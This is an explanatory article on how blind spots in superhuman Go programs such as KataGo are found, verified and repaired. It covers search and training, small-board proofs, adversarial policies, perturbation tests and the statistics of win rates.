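# Blind spots of superhuman Go programs: how they are found, explained and repaired

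## Go, and how AlphaGo-style programs choose a move

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to control more of the board than the other. It began in China more than 2,500 years ago, and over 20 million people play it today. For a long time computer programs played no better than strong amateurs, but in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol four games to one. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had expected play at that level to be at least ten years away.

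The best programs are now much stronger than that AlphaGo, and humans do not beat them in ordinary play. They still have blind spots, which are kinds of positions that a strong program misjudges systematically and reproducibly. The best-known one concerns groups of stones that form a ring, where a program may miss a capture that a beginner would see coming. Understanding this requires knowing the rules of Go and, fairly exactly, how such a program chooses its moves.

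### The rules

The board has 19 lines in each direction, and players put stones on the points where the lines cross. Black goes first. Stones don't move once placed, but the opponent can capture them. The rules vary slightly between countries. Programmers tend to use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which *The game of Go* states in ten short sentences.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, which all its stones share. A group with one liberty left is in atari, and if the opponent fills that liberty, the whole group is removed from the board.

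Here is a small capture in a corner of the board. O is White, X is Black, and White plays elsewhere on the board between Black's moves.

```
    start       Black b2     Black a2     Black c1
3  . . . .      . . . .      . . . .      . . . .
2  . . . .      . X . .      X X . .      X X . .
1  O O . .      O O . .      O O . .      . . X .
   a b c d      a b c d      a b c d      a b c d
```

The two white stones start with three liberties: a2, b2 and c1. Black plays b2, which leaves two, and then a2, which leaves only c1 and puts the stones in atari. White could escape by playing c1, which would give the group liberties at c2 and d1. White plays elsewhere instead, so Black plays c1 and removes both white stones from the board.

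After each move, the player removes any opposing group without liberties first, and only then any group of their own. An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. If a group has a single one-point eye and no other liberty, the opponent can play into the eye and capture the group, because the group's stones are removed first. If the group has two such eyes, the opponent would have to fill both. The first stone would capture nothing and have no liberties, so it would be removed immediately (many rule sets forbid the move). A group with two eyes is therefore permanently alive. A group that cannot make two eyes, or escape in some other way, is dead, even if its stones stay on the board until the end of the game.

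In a capturing race, two opposing groups surround each other, neither has two eyes, and each can survive only by capturing the other. In simple cases, the group with more liberties wins, or the player to move wins if both groups have the same number.

The ko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Without it, after Black captures a single stone, White could sometimes capture the capturing stone immediately and restore the earlier position, and the players could repeat this forever. Under the rule, White must play elsewhere before retaking, normally making a threat that Black has to answer. A fight in one corner can therefore depend on which threats exist in the opposite corner.

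A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side then gets one point for each of its stones on the board and one for each empty point that only its own stones border. White usually gets extra points, called komi, to make up for moving second; 7.5 is common.

At the end of a game, human players normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Without such an agreement, the Tromp-Taylor rules count the board as it stands, which can change the score a lot. *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Alberta, gives an example on a board with six intersections where Black wins by three points if a dead white stone stays on the board and by six if the players agree to remove it.

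### How the program searches

AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games, but DeepMind used none to train its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero's design, which almost every strong Go program since has followed.

The program's central component is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose parameters come from training. The network takes the board position and recent moves as input and produces two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for each possible move, including the pass. The value estimates who will win, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. People often call these outputs the policy network and the value network, even when one network produces both, as it does here.

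A program could play the move with the highest policy probability, which researchers call playing without search. Normally it looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass, called a visit, starts from the current position and follows a sequence of moves and replies until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds that position, runs the network on it once, and uses the resulting value to update an average for every move along the path.

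At each step down the tree, the program takes the move with the highest

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value, for the player choosing the move, of the positions the search has reached through that move. P is the policy's probability for the move. The count n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the total for all moves from the same position. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. It is 1.1 in KataGo, the program that *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) introduced. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves with a high policy probability, and it shrinks as a move's visits add up.

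A move without any visits has no Q, so KataGo uses the average value of the position the move is played from, minus a penalty of at most 0.2. When the search first tries the move then depends heavily on the policy. Suppose one move has a probability of 0.9 and an average value that stays at 0.2, and there is a single unvisited alternative. If the alternative has a probability of 0.01, the formula gives it a first visit after about 460 visits to the first move. If its probability is 0.001, that takes more than 31,000 visits. The search may therefore never try an excellent move that the policy rates at one in a thousand.

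When the search has used up its visits, the program plays the move that received the most. In training games, it often picks a move at random instead, with probability proportional to each move's visits, to add variety.

### Training on the results of search

The network starts with random parameters and the program plays against itself, searching at every turn. This is self-play. Each position from these games yields two training targets: π, the share of visits that each move received, and z, the final result, +1 or −1 for the player to move. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce

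(z − v)² − π · log p

where v is the network's value and p its policy (a further small term keeps the parameters from growing too large). The first part pulls the value towards the actual result, the second pulls the policy towards the visit shares. The updated network plays the next batch of games.

A network can get stronger by copying the program built around it, because the network plus search plays better than the network alone. Suppose the policy favours a move that loses a group five turns later. The search follows the line to the capture and finds bad values there, so the move's Q falls and the remaining visits go to other moves. The visit shares now favour a better move than the policy did, and training pushes the policy towards it. Next time the network proposes the better move at once, and the search can use its visits further down the tree. The value improves as well, because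 it learns from games between stronger players. All of this depends on the position coming up in self-play and the search finding the refutation.

AlphaGo Zero is much stronger with search than when its neural network plays alone. Silver and colleagues rated the final version at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without. On their version of the Elo rating scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

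After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute this result mainly to the new training algorithm. The program learned Go in a different order from people. It was late to master the ladder, a run of ataris that can chase a group across the board, which human beginners learn in their first lessons.

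Later the same year, DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) generalised the method into one algorithm, AlphaZero, for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero updated a single network continually, whereas AlphaGo Zero had used a new network to generate games only after it beat the current best by a clear margin. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

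### KataGo

Others then reproduced the method publicly. Leela Zero, an online project, spread its training over many people's computers for several years, and Facebook built ELF OpenGo. David Wu's KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors, which Wu estimates was about a fiftieth of the computation ELF OpenGo used. KataGo keeps the AlphaZero loop and adds several improvements, three of which matter for what follows.

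The first is whole-board pooling. Each layer of the earlier networks passed information only between neighbouring points, so information needed many layers to cross the board. At a few places in its network, KataGo computes averages and maxima over the entire board and feeds them back to every point. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu illustrates the benefit with ko, where the right local move may depend on threats in a far corner.

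KataGo also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game. A win or loss alone doesn't show which part of the board went wrong. If the network has misjudged one corner, the ownership target shows that the error is in that corner. KataGo uses this prediction only for training, not for choosing moves.

Wu also designed some input features by hand. One set marks each stone whose group has one, two or three liberties, so the network does not have to work out that a group is in atari. Others mark stones that a ladder would capture, and areas that are safe even if their owner always passes.

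Wu tested the additions by leaving them out one at a time in training runs of about two days. The full version learned roughly 1.6 times as fast as one without pooling, 1.65 times as fast as one without the ownership and score predictions, and 1.55 times as fast as one without the hand-made inputs and two small shortcuts for ending games. These figures measure general learning speed, not how well the network judges any rare kind of position.

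Researchers who look for blind spots mostly work with KataGo. Wang, Gleave and colleagues chose it for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) because it was the strongest program available to the public, and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Its code is open, so anyone can run the network on any position. Its training history is also open, so researchers can test early, weak versions against late ones, or look up what kinds of game a network learned from. KataGo's public training run moved to a newer type of network, the transformer, in August 2026. By November of that year, the run had produced 958 networks and more than 106 million training games.

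How strong the program is on a given day depends on the network and on the number of visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimated this for the best KataGo network of 2022, on a scale where the top human stood at 3,845 Elo:

| Search per move | Estimated Elo | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| none | about 2,740 | weak professional |
| 8 visits | about 3,060 | within the world's top 500 |
| more than 128 visits | not given | superhuman |
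| 512 visits | about 4,500 | over 600 points above the top player |

These are extrapolations from ELF OpenGo's 20 straight wins over four leading professionals. They link results between programs, assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a predictable margin. The margin at 512 visits is large enough to allow for considerable error. The boundary near 128 visits is less certain and applies only to that network. Wu rated his smallest network a strong amateur even at 1,600 visits.

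The assumption fails in at least one case. Wang and colleagues trained a program that wins nearly all its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, far into the superhuman range, but it loses to human amateurs. It wins by steering the game towards a position that KataGo misjudges, using a plan that a novice would see and stop. An Elo rating reflects a program's average performance over the opponents and positions it normally meets, and by that measure KataGo is far stronger than any human. The puzzle is how such a strong program can lose a large group when the rules are built into its search and the liberties are marked in its input.

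## How to establish that a superhuman program has made a mistake

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one, but with a two-stone handicap. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, the handicap put Shin 18.5 points ahead before the first move of the deciding game. Shin also had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. If the best human needs that much help, a professional who dislikes an ordinary KataGo move is usually wrong, so human opinion can't settle whether the move is good.

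Go has no chance and no hidden information, so every position has a fixed value, which is the winning margin if both sides play perfectly from there. A move is a mistake if it lowers that margin for the player who makes it. But nobody knows the value of almost every position on the full board, so researchers have to rely instead on proofs of smaller questions, deeper search by the same program, and lines of play short enough for a person to check.

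### Proofs on small boards

A proof that one player wins is a tree of moves. It needs only one winning move at each of the winner's turns, but it must cover every legal move by the loser. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) uses two such proofs to find the exact value of an empty board. One shows that Black wins if komi is half a point below that value, and the other shows that White wins if komi is half a point above it.

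Their solver has solved most boards of up to 30 points. Black wins by 25 on 5×5, taking the whole board, but by only 4 on 5×6. The 6×6 board is still unsolved, and they estimate that solving it would take about 50 days on a machine running 192 threads. The computation grows roughly tenfold for every two or three points added, so this kind of proof is not practical for a full board, which has 361 points.

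Proofs also show how much a verdict can depend on the rules. An earlier solver, MIGOS, had found that Black captures everything on a 4×7 board and wins by 28, using a simpler ko rule under which a pass lifts the ban on retaking. Kharma and Schintke proved that Black wins by only 12 under the whole-board ko rule. They then solved the positions in MIGOS's best line under that rule, working backwards from the end, and found that White's 26th move was a 25-point mistake. It lost all 28 points, when another move would have held Black to 3. That other move leads to a ko in which Black can't recapture, because doing so would repeat an earlier position, so White's group survives. Under the simpler rule, Black can pass, retake and win everything anyway, so the 26th move doesn't change the result.

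No one has proved the value of 7×7 or 9×9, but there is strong analysis of both. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo spent at least two months on 7×7 and 8×8. It confirmed many human lines, some from the 1990s, and found a surprising move that gains Black a point under Japanese rules. The KataGo project's opening-book site describes the 7×7 analysis as "possibly approaching optimal".

On 9×9 the ordinary network kept finding refutations of its own play, so Wu trained a special version for several months, partly on positions that the network had misjudged. Even so, an evaluation of 70% in the resulting book means that the position's true value is still uncertain, because it can only be a win, a loss or a draw. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that further analysis made the book about 70% larger. Most lines listed as draws in the older version stayed draws, and the announcement mentions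 no known refutation of a major opening. But some positions deep in the book changed from winning to losing. Wu guesses that the best programs already play many 9×9 games without a real mistake, but nobody can check this.

### Proofs of life and death

A proof is possible on a full-size board if the question is narrow enough, such as whether one player can save a particular group (a life-and-death problem). Earlier solvers for these problems needed a person to mark the area to search. Too small an area could leave out the solution, while too large an area made the search take too long.

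Relevance-zone search works out the area itself. If White can answer a Black move by making two eyes, that result depends only on the stones and empty points in a certain region, the relevance zone. The solver can then treat every Black move outside the zone as a pass and give the same reply to all of them. For a position earlier in the tree, it combines the zones of the continuations it needs. A line ends when the group would survive even if the opponent could play any number of moves in a row. The method also applies to whole-board questions. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) describes its use on 7×7 Killall-Go, a variant in which Black starts with two stones and must kill all of White's stones. Many experts believe that White wins this game.

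Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go*, tested two versions of their solver on 106 full-board problems from the *Life and Death Dictionary* by the grandmaster Cho Chikun. The first version stored results for whole-board positions. The second stored only the pattern inside the zone and could reuse a result wherever that pattern recurred. With five minutes per problem, enough to search about 200,000 positions, the first version solved 68 problems and the second solved those and 15 more. Neither solved the remaining 23. A method that relied on hand-marked areas had solved 11. With no time limit, the first version could also solve the 15 problems that only the second had solved in five minutes.

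An amateur 6-dan player picked seven of the solved problems for closer study:

| Problem | Positions searched, whole-board storage | Positions searched, pattern storage | What stood out |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 184,990 | 90,649 | unnecessary ataris stretched the zone |
| 2 | 219,067 | 94,313 | zone reached areas not shown in the book |
| 3 | 450,401 | 50,212 | second answer, with less territory |
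| 4 | 59,898 | 26,871 | second answer, missing from the book |
| 5 | 373,086 | 12,566 | policy preferred a slower solution |
| 6 | 522,342 | 46,557 | value favoured the losing side |
| 7 | 251,137 | 22,992 | value favoured the losing side |

Cho's book gives one move as the only correct answer to Problem 4, but the solver proved that another move also saves the group, so even a respected expert's answer key can be incomplete. In Problem 3, the book rejects the second answer because it leaves Black with less territory, although the group lives. The solver only had to save the group, so its proof does not establish that the move is best in a real game, where the lost territory might decide the result.

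### Policy, value or search

Once the right answer is known, researchers can look for what caused the mistake. The policy may give the right move such a low probability that the search hardly tries it. The value estimate may be wrong, so the search tries the move and drops it. Or both may be good enough, and the search just needs more visits.

The solver of Shih and colleagues used a small network, trained as in AlphaZero, to favour quick wins. In one example, Problem 5, the network's policy gave a slow solution a probability of 0.24 and a faster one 0.13. The version of the solver with whole-board storage ran about 300,000 simulations on the slow move before it solved the problem with the faster one. This is a fairly mild policy error, since both moves work.

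In Problem 7, by contrast, the policy found the correct move but the value estimate was wrong. White has to sacrifice three stones in the corner, and the policy ranked the correct first move second, with a probability of 0.11. The value after that move was 0.99 for Black, close to certainty, even though White lives. As the search went on, Black's average value fell to −0.95. A search that stopped before the average fell could easily have rejected the move.

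Problem 6 contains a similar value error. The problem depends on *ishinoshita*, a technique in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures back in the space those stones leave. In one position the network gave White a value of 0.99 although Black was winning. Shih and colleagues suggest that such patterns may be too rare in the training games, but they did not test this by adding more examples.

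The same diagnosis works for any program whose network can be inspected. A researcher can check the policy's probability for the known good move, then play the move and check the network's value for the resulting position without search. If the value is wrong, more visits to the move won't help until the search gets past the misjudged positions. If the value is right but the probability is tiny, the search has to be made to consider the move. If both look fine, the researcher can raise the number of visits and note when the program changes its choice. This last kind of mistake depends on the search budget, so a report of it should state the number of visits.

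### The program as its own referee

The easiest way to check a KataGo move is to run KataGo with more search. This works in any position and often produces a concrete refutation that a person can play through. But the deeper search uses the same network, so if the network misjudges the positions at the end of every important line, the extra visits may only make the wrong answer look more certain. KataGo fails to solve some positions even with a billion visits. Another program provides a better check, but only if it doesn't share the error.

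The choice of what to count also matters. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used KataGo at 1,000 visits to judge 200 games between professionals and 200 between various Go programs. They counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points compared with KataGo's choice. By this measure, the programs erred on 21.0% of their moves and the professionals on 5.0%.

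The result is misleading, because programs that are far ahead give up points to make the win safer, and programs that are far behind play on with hopeless invasions where a human would resign. Cerioli and colleagues therefore cut off each game when either side's estimated chance of winning first passed 90%. This cutoff alone changed the error rates to 2.1% for the programs and 4.4% for the professionals. Cerioli and colleagues also warn that KataGo may favour programs built like itself, and that it can systematically misjudge some group configurations.

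### Refutations that people can check

Checking a refutation is much easier than finding one. A person who could never beat KataGo can still count the liberties of two groups in a capturing race, and recognizing a capture takes no expertise. In the games it lost to the adversary of Wang and colleagues, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost a large group. The final score shows that either the estimate or a later move was wrong. An expert can then work backwards to the last position in which the group could still escape or win the race, much as Kharma and Schintke did with proofs on 4×7.

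To establish a mistake, an expert has to show the refutation, including answers to the defender's best attempts. This works for positions with a short forcing line, where each move leaves the opponent only a few sensible replies. It doesn't work for a quiet opening move that may lose two points a hundred moves later. A move that looks absurd isn't necessarily a mistake. On a 1×12 board, Kharma and Schintke found a position where Black must fill one of its own eyes and let White capture three stones. This looks like a beginner's mistake, but it is the only move that wins, because it changes which positions the ko rule forbids later.

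### Igo Hatsuyōron 120

All of these methods fail on some positions, such as problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection of 183 problems from the early 1700s. The problem fills the whole board. Its original solution may be lost, and players have long argued about the answer. The difficulty comes from a *hanezeki*, a rare situation in which a chain of more than a dozen stones is in atari, but the opponent has to wait to capture it because capturing at the wrong moment loses a larger race.

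Wu told Go Magic that a program trained only for normal play is "basically hopeless" here, because a huge group in atari can almost always be captured. He therefore trained a version of KataGo on the problem. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, about 70% of its self-play games began from the problem and the rest were ordinary games. Of those 70%, only a sixth started from the original position, and the others started from positions along earlier human solutions and the program's own preferred lines.

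About halfway through the first week, the program began to play promising moves that Wu had not seen in the human analyses. Volunteers continued the training and studied the results. By February 2022, after about eleven months of training in total, they had a main line of 205 moves that ended with White one point ahead. Redecker (2022), in *Igo Hatsuyôron 120*, reports that the best line stayed the same under further training. Because many of the training games started from human solutions, the program did not independently confirm human work. Cassandra (2019), in *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, a forum post from early in the project, writes that no person or AI could have found a complete solution without the study group of the professional Fujisawa Hideyuki.

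The analysis is still changing. *The Non-Main-Semeai Solutions* (Igo Hatsuyôron 120, 2026) describes a newer network, in training since May 2024, that plays 16-game matches against an older specialised one. The two networks evaluate some moves differently. In *News From the Main Semeai World* (Igo Hatsuyôron 120, 2026), the newer network tends to insert a White move that the older one evaluates as clearly good for Black, probably because the older network has explored the line less.

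Whether an alternative line counts as a solution now depends on match results and self-play. Redecker (2026) accepts one variation as viable after Black's success rate in self-play settled just above 50% and the newer network played it as well as the older one. Redecker leaves the question open for another variation, where the rate fluctuated around 45% and the newer network still lagged behind the older one. These results are good evidence about how the two networks play but weaker evidence about perfect play, because both networks come from the same program and could make the same mistakes.

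### Telling an exploit from a stronger player

No program plays perfect Go, so a sufficiently strong opponent could beat KataGo without exploiting a blind spot, and a loss alone does not show that one exists. Wang and colleagues therefore look for non-transitivity, a rock-paper-scissors pattern. Their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs, even a novice, can beat the adversary. A player that was simply better than KataGo would beat the amateurs too.

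Researchers also limit how much computation the adversary may use. Otherwise someone could beat KataGo by training a copy of it for longer or letting the copy search more. The adversary that makes KataGo lose large ring-shaped groups was trained with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It searched 600 visits per move, against as many as ten million for KataGo. A limit alone would not be enough, since a more efficient training method might produce a truly stronger player with little computation. The rock-paper-scissors test rules that out, and the amount of computation used shows how hard the weakness was to find.

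A successful adversary also gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain against it beyond the value of the game under perfect play. It is only a lower bound because a better adversary may exist, and nobody can calculate the true value for full-size Go. If an adversary fails, KataGo may still be just as exploitable by a different attack.

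### How many games a claim needs

A single game can prove that a program made a mistake if the refutation holds, but estimating how often an attack works takes many games. At ten million visits per move, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games (72%) to the adversary. The true rate could be noticeably higher or lower, and a Clopper-Pearson interval gives a range of plausible values.

For 36 wins in 50, the 95% interval for the win rate is 57.5% to 83.8%. The lower end is the rate at which 36 *or more* wins would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which 36 *or fewer* would. The adversary therefore wins more often than not, but 50 games are too few to estimate its win rate more precisely. At one million visits it won 41 of 50, which gives an interval of about 69% to 91%. The two intervals overlap so much that these 100 games are not enough to tell whether the extra search helped.

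With no wins, the lower end is zero and the upper end U has a simple formula. For 400 games,

(1 − U)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.025, so U = 1 − 0.025^(1/400) ≈ 0.0092

| Result | Observed win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| 36 wins in 50 | 72% | 57.5–83.8% |
| 1,007 wins in 1,052 | 95.7% | 94.3–96.9% |
| 0 wins in 50 | 0% | 0–7.1% |
| 0 wins in 400 | 0% | 0–0.92% |

After 400 games without a loss, the program could still be losing almost one game in a hundred. Lowering that upper limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,700 games without a loss. The calculation assumes that the games are independent. If both programs choose their moves without randomness, they may repeat the same game 400 times, which gives a sample of only one game. The limit applies only to the opponent, network and search settings tested, so a new adversary requires a new set of games.

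## Failures found in games and in specially built positions

People can find blind spots without training a program to look for them. They can study the games a program loses, set up positions they expect to be difficult, or change an ordinary position slightly and see whether the program still finds the right move.

### Move 78 of AlphaGo's fourth game

Lee Sedol lost the first three games of his 2016 match against AlphaGo and won the fourth with White. According to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, a match report by DeepMind's chief executive (Hassabis, 2016), AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game. Lee then played move 78 in the middle of the board. AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79 and resigned after 180 moves.

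DeepMind's Hassabis posted that day that the value network gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and that this estimate "dived on move 87" (quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer*, 2016). By then AlphaGo had played moves 81, 83 and 85 based on a bad estimate.

Move 78, which commentators called brilliant, may not have worked against the best defence. A reply in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016) reports that two commentators could not make the move succeed if Black answered correctly. If the move does not work, AlphaGo was still winning after it was played, and the failure was AlphaGo's answer.

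AlphaGo then played badly. Kierulf (2016), in *Wishful Thinking*, points to moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost AlphaGo points or future opportunities. Kierulf explains that AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, not its margin, and when that chance is already low, losing a few more points barely reduces it. The later moves are therefore poor evidence of further blind spots.

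In June 2016 Aja Huang of DeepMind discussed the game in a talk at Leiden University. According to forum members' notes in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a thread started by wineandgolover, his slide listed two possible causes, both with question marks. The right answer may have been too deep in the search tree, or the value network may have been weak because its training set contained too few similar positions. Huang said that the latest version answered move 78 correctly, and one listener had the impression that DeepMind had mostly just trained it for longer. That doesn't show which cause was right, because longer training improves both the value estimates and the policy that guides the search. Someone in the audience asked how many similar holes the network still had, but a correct answer in one position doesn't show that either.

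In game 5, AlphaGo's exchange at move 58 killed one of its own groups and looked like another collapse. In *Challenge Match*, Fan checked the program's data and found that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed. This alone would prove little, since the estimate had also stayed high just after the mistake in game 4. But in game 5 it then rose to above 70% by move 68 and 92% by move 144, and AlphaGo won. Fan still thinks the exchange was a poor move, though not a losing one.

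### Ladders

Move 78 was a problem for one program in one position, but many programs have had the same trouble with ladders. Here is a complete ladder on a small board, with Black (X) to move and White (O) trying to escape.

```
    start          4 moves later  10 moves later  Black e5
5  . . . . .      . . . . .      . . . X .       . . . X X
4  . . . . .      . . . . .      . . X O O       . . X . .
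3  . . . . .      . X O . .      . X O O X       . X . . X
2  X O . . .      X O O X .      X O O X .       X . . X .
1  . X X . .      . X X . .      . X X . .       . X X . .
   a b c d e      a b c d e      a b c d e       a b c d e
```

The white stone on b2 has two liberties, b3 and c2. Black plays b3, which is atari, and White runs to c2. White's group again has two liberties, c3 and d2. Black plays d2, another atari, and White runs to c3. (If Black had played c3 instead, White could have run to d2 and had three liberties.) The same pattern repeats along the diagonal: Black c4, White d3, Black e3, White d4, Black d5, White e4. White has now reached the edge of the board and has only one liberty, e5, so Black plays there and captures six stones.

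A single stone elsewhere can reverse the result. Suppose a white stone had been on d4 from the start. When White reaches d3, the running group joins that stone and has three liberties, so Black can't put it in atari with the next move. Black is then left with scattered stones and a white group running between them, which is usually disastrous.

On a full-size board, a ladder can run for dozens of moves, and its outcome can depend on a stone in the opposite corner. People read it easily because almost every move is forced and the shape never changes. The length is a problem for a tree search because each visit adds only one position to the tree. The search needs at least 30 visits along a single line to reach the end of a 30-move ladder, and in practice more, because it also tries other moves. Until then, it relies on the network's estimate of whether the group escapes.

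Shih and colleagues note that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders. Wang and colleagues report the same problem in many programs, in a list of known weaknesses based largely on discussions with David Wu. The problem is worst early in training and with little search, but it still occurs with thousands of visits per move.

KataGo avoids ladder mistakes with a hand-written routine that reads ladders and passes the result to the network as an input. (Leela Zero has no such input, so researchers have used it to study how a network represents ladders internally.) The routine works well because a ladder is simple to define in code, but programmers can't write a similar routine for a weakness they don't know about.

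### Large groups, the Flying Dagger and mirror Go

Programs also sometimes miss that a group is about to be captured, even when seeing this doesn't require reading a long sequence of moves. Users of Leela Zero collected positions in which its network failed to detect that a large group was in atari, or would be after a certain move. According to Wang and colleagues, the known examples involve very large groups in slightly unusual situations that an intermediate player would easily judge correctly.

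Leela Zero's input shows where the stones are but not how many liberties they have. To recognise atari, the network has to combine information from every part of the group, which may stretch across most of the board. KataGo's liberty inputs reduce this problem, but they describe only the current position and mark only groups with three liberties or fewer. A group with eight liberties gets no mark, even if the opponent has already surrounded it and will win the capturing race.

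A third weakness comes from opening play. A joseki is a standard sequence of moves in a corner, and the one called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger is exceptionally complicated. In some variations, a player has to find an unusual move to avoid a disadvantage. A program may never learn to find that move through self-play, because its search can overlook a move that its policy rates as very unlikely.

As a remedy, Wu added a large collection of Flying Dagger variations to KataGo's training. This is more flexible than a hand-written routine because the network learns the moves itself, but someone still has to identify and collect the variations that cause trouble. As of 2023, other programs still played some of the Flying Dagger variations badly.

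In mirror Go, one player copies each of the opponent's moves on the diagonally opposite side of the board. If White copies and the symmetry lasts, the board ends up about even and White wins through komi. Programmers typically don't train Go programs to handle this or build in a defence against it. But the program has most of the game to come across a move that is good for ordinary reasons and also breaks the symmetry. Wang and colleagues therefore describe mirror Go as a trick that occasionally wins a game rather than a consistent weakness.

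### A board with a simple winning rule

A researcher who builds a position by hand doesn't have to worry about how it could arise. Wang and colleagues made one in which Black's stones form several disconnected columns, with a large white group on the right. Black moves first and can always win with a simple rule:

- If White plays between two of Black's disconnected groups, connect those two groups immediately.
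- Otherwise, connect any two groups that are still disconnected.

White needs to fill two empty spaces to separate a pair of neighbouring groups. When White takes one, Black takes the other, so White never completes the cut. In the end all of Black's columns are connected and surround the large white group, which Black captures.

When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the games. Wang and colleagues suggest that the plan is difficult because it is long. Each reply is easy, but Black has to get every one right. If Black plays elsewhere even once when White threatens to cut, White takes the second space, the wall has a permanent hole, and the white group may live.

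A small error rate is therefore enough to lose many games. If Black makes n replies and fails at each with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of getting through is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With 20 replies and an error rate of 2.5% per reply, the chance of making no errors is 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.60, which would give the observed 40% losses. With 50 replies, an error rate of about 1% would give the same result. These numbers of replies are only examples, and the real errors may not be independent.

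Wang and colleagues compare the position to cliff walking, a standard reinforcement learning exercise in which an agent has to walk along the edge of a cliff and one wrong step sends it over. Their explanation is a conjecture, and the network might also misjudge the disconnected wall from the start, in which case the length of the plan would matter less. One test would be to build versions with fewer gaps and see whether Black's losses fall as the formula predicts.

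### Adding stones that should not matter

Building positions by hand is slow, so Lan, Zhang and colleagues automated it in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022). They took positions from real games and added one or two stones that should make no difference.

Lan and colleagues took one of their positions from an AlphaGo Zero self-play game. Black can kill a large white group by playing at E1, and KataGo with 50 visits finds the move. They then added two meaningless stones at the edge of the board, at B19 and P1. KataGo switched to E11, which saves four black stones but gives up the much larger capture. The policy's probability for E1 had become so small that 50 visits were not enough to discover how good the move was.

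They used a stronger player, KataGo's 40-block network with 800 visits per move, to check that the right answer stays the same. Its estimate of the chance of winning, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change by at most 0.1 when the stones are added. Each added stone must also be worth no more than a pass, within the same tolerance, and must lie in an area that clearly belongs to one player. The same player must be to move as before, so a single added stone is paired with a pass, and if two stones are added, one is black and the other white.

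The examiner can make the same mistake as the program under test, especially if both use KataGo's network. Lan and colleagues therefore also had the examiner evaluate the altered position after the move it had preferred in the original position, and they used that result if it was better than the examiner's own.

They looked for two kinds of error. In a value error, the program's estimate is within 0.15 of the examiner's in the original position but differs from the examiner's by at least 0.5 in the altered one. In a policy error, the program chooses a good move in the original position and a move that loses at least 0.5 in the altered one. They also required the original move to remain good after the alteration and the new move to be bad in the original position, so a person can compare the two moves directly.

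### Searching for the stones

An average game produced about 600,000 altered positions, too many to run the examiner on each. To save time, Lan and colleagues worked backwards from the end of each game. A stone that affects the result late in the game usually affects it earlier too, so once they had found that a stone mattered, they did not need to keep checking it.

The other saving follows from the conditions themselves. Let v′ be the tested program's estimate for the altered position, V′ the examiner's estimate for it, and V the examiner's estimate for the original. A value error requires v′ and V′ to differ by at least 0.5, while V and V′ may differ by at most 0.1. It follows that

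|v′ − V| ≥ |v′ − V′| − |V − V′| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

V is already known, so the search needs only one quick run of the tested network to get v′. If v′ is within 0.4 of V, the altered position can't qualify, so the examiner doesn't need to evaluate it. This test removed more than 99% of the candidates. In most settings, the complete method was at least about a hundred times as fast as checking everything.

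Without search, all four programs tested were easy to mislead. By adding up to two stones, Lan and colleagues found a policy error in 92% of games for KataGo and in 96% or 97% for Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a research program called CGI. They found value errors in at least 98% of games for each program. KataGo, the strongest of the four, was the hardest to mislead into a bad move, but its value estimate was easier to mislead than those of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

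They then tested KataGo with search on 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games:

| Visits per move | Value error, up to two stones | Policy error, one stone | Policy error, up to two stones |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 79% | 100% |
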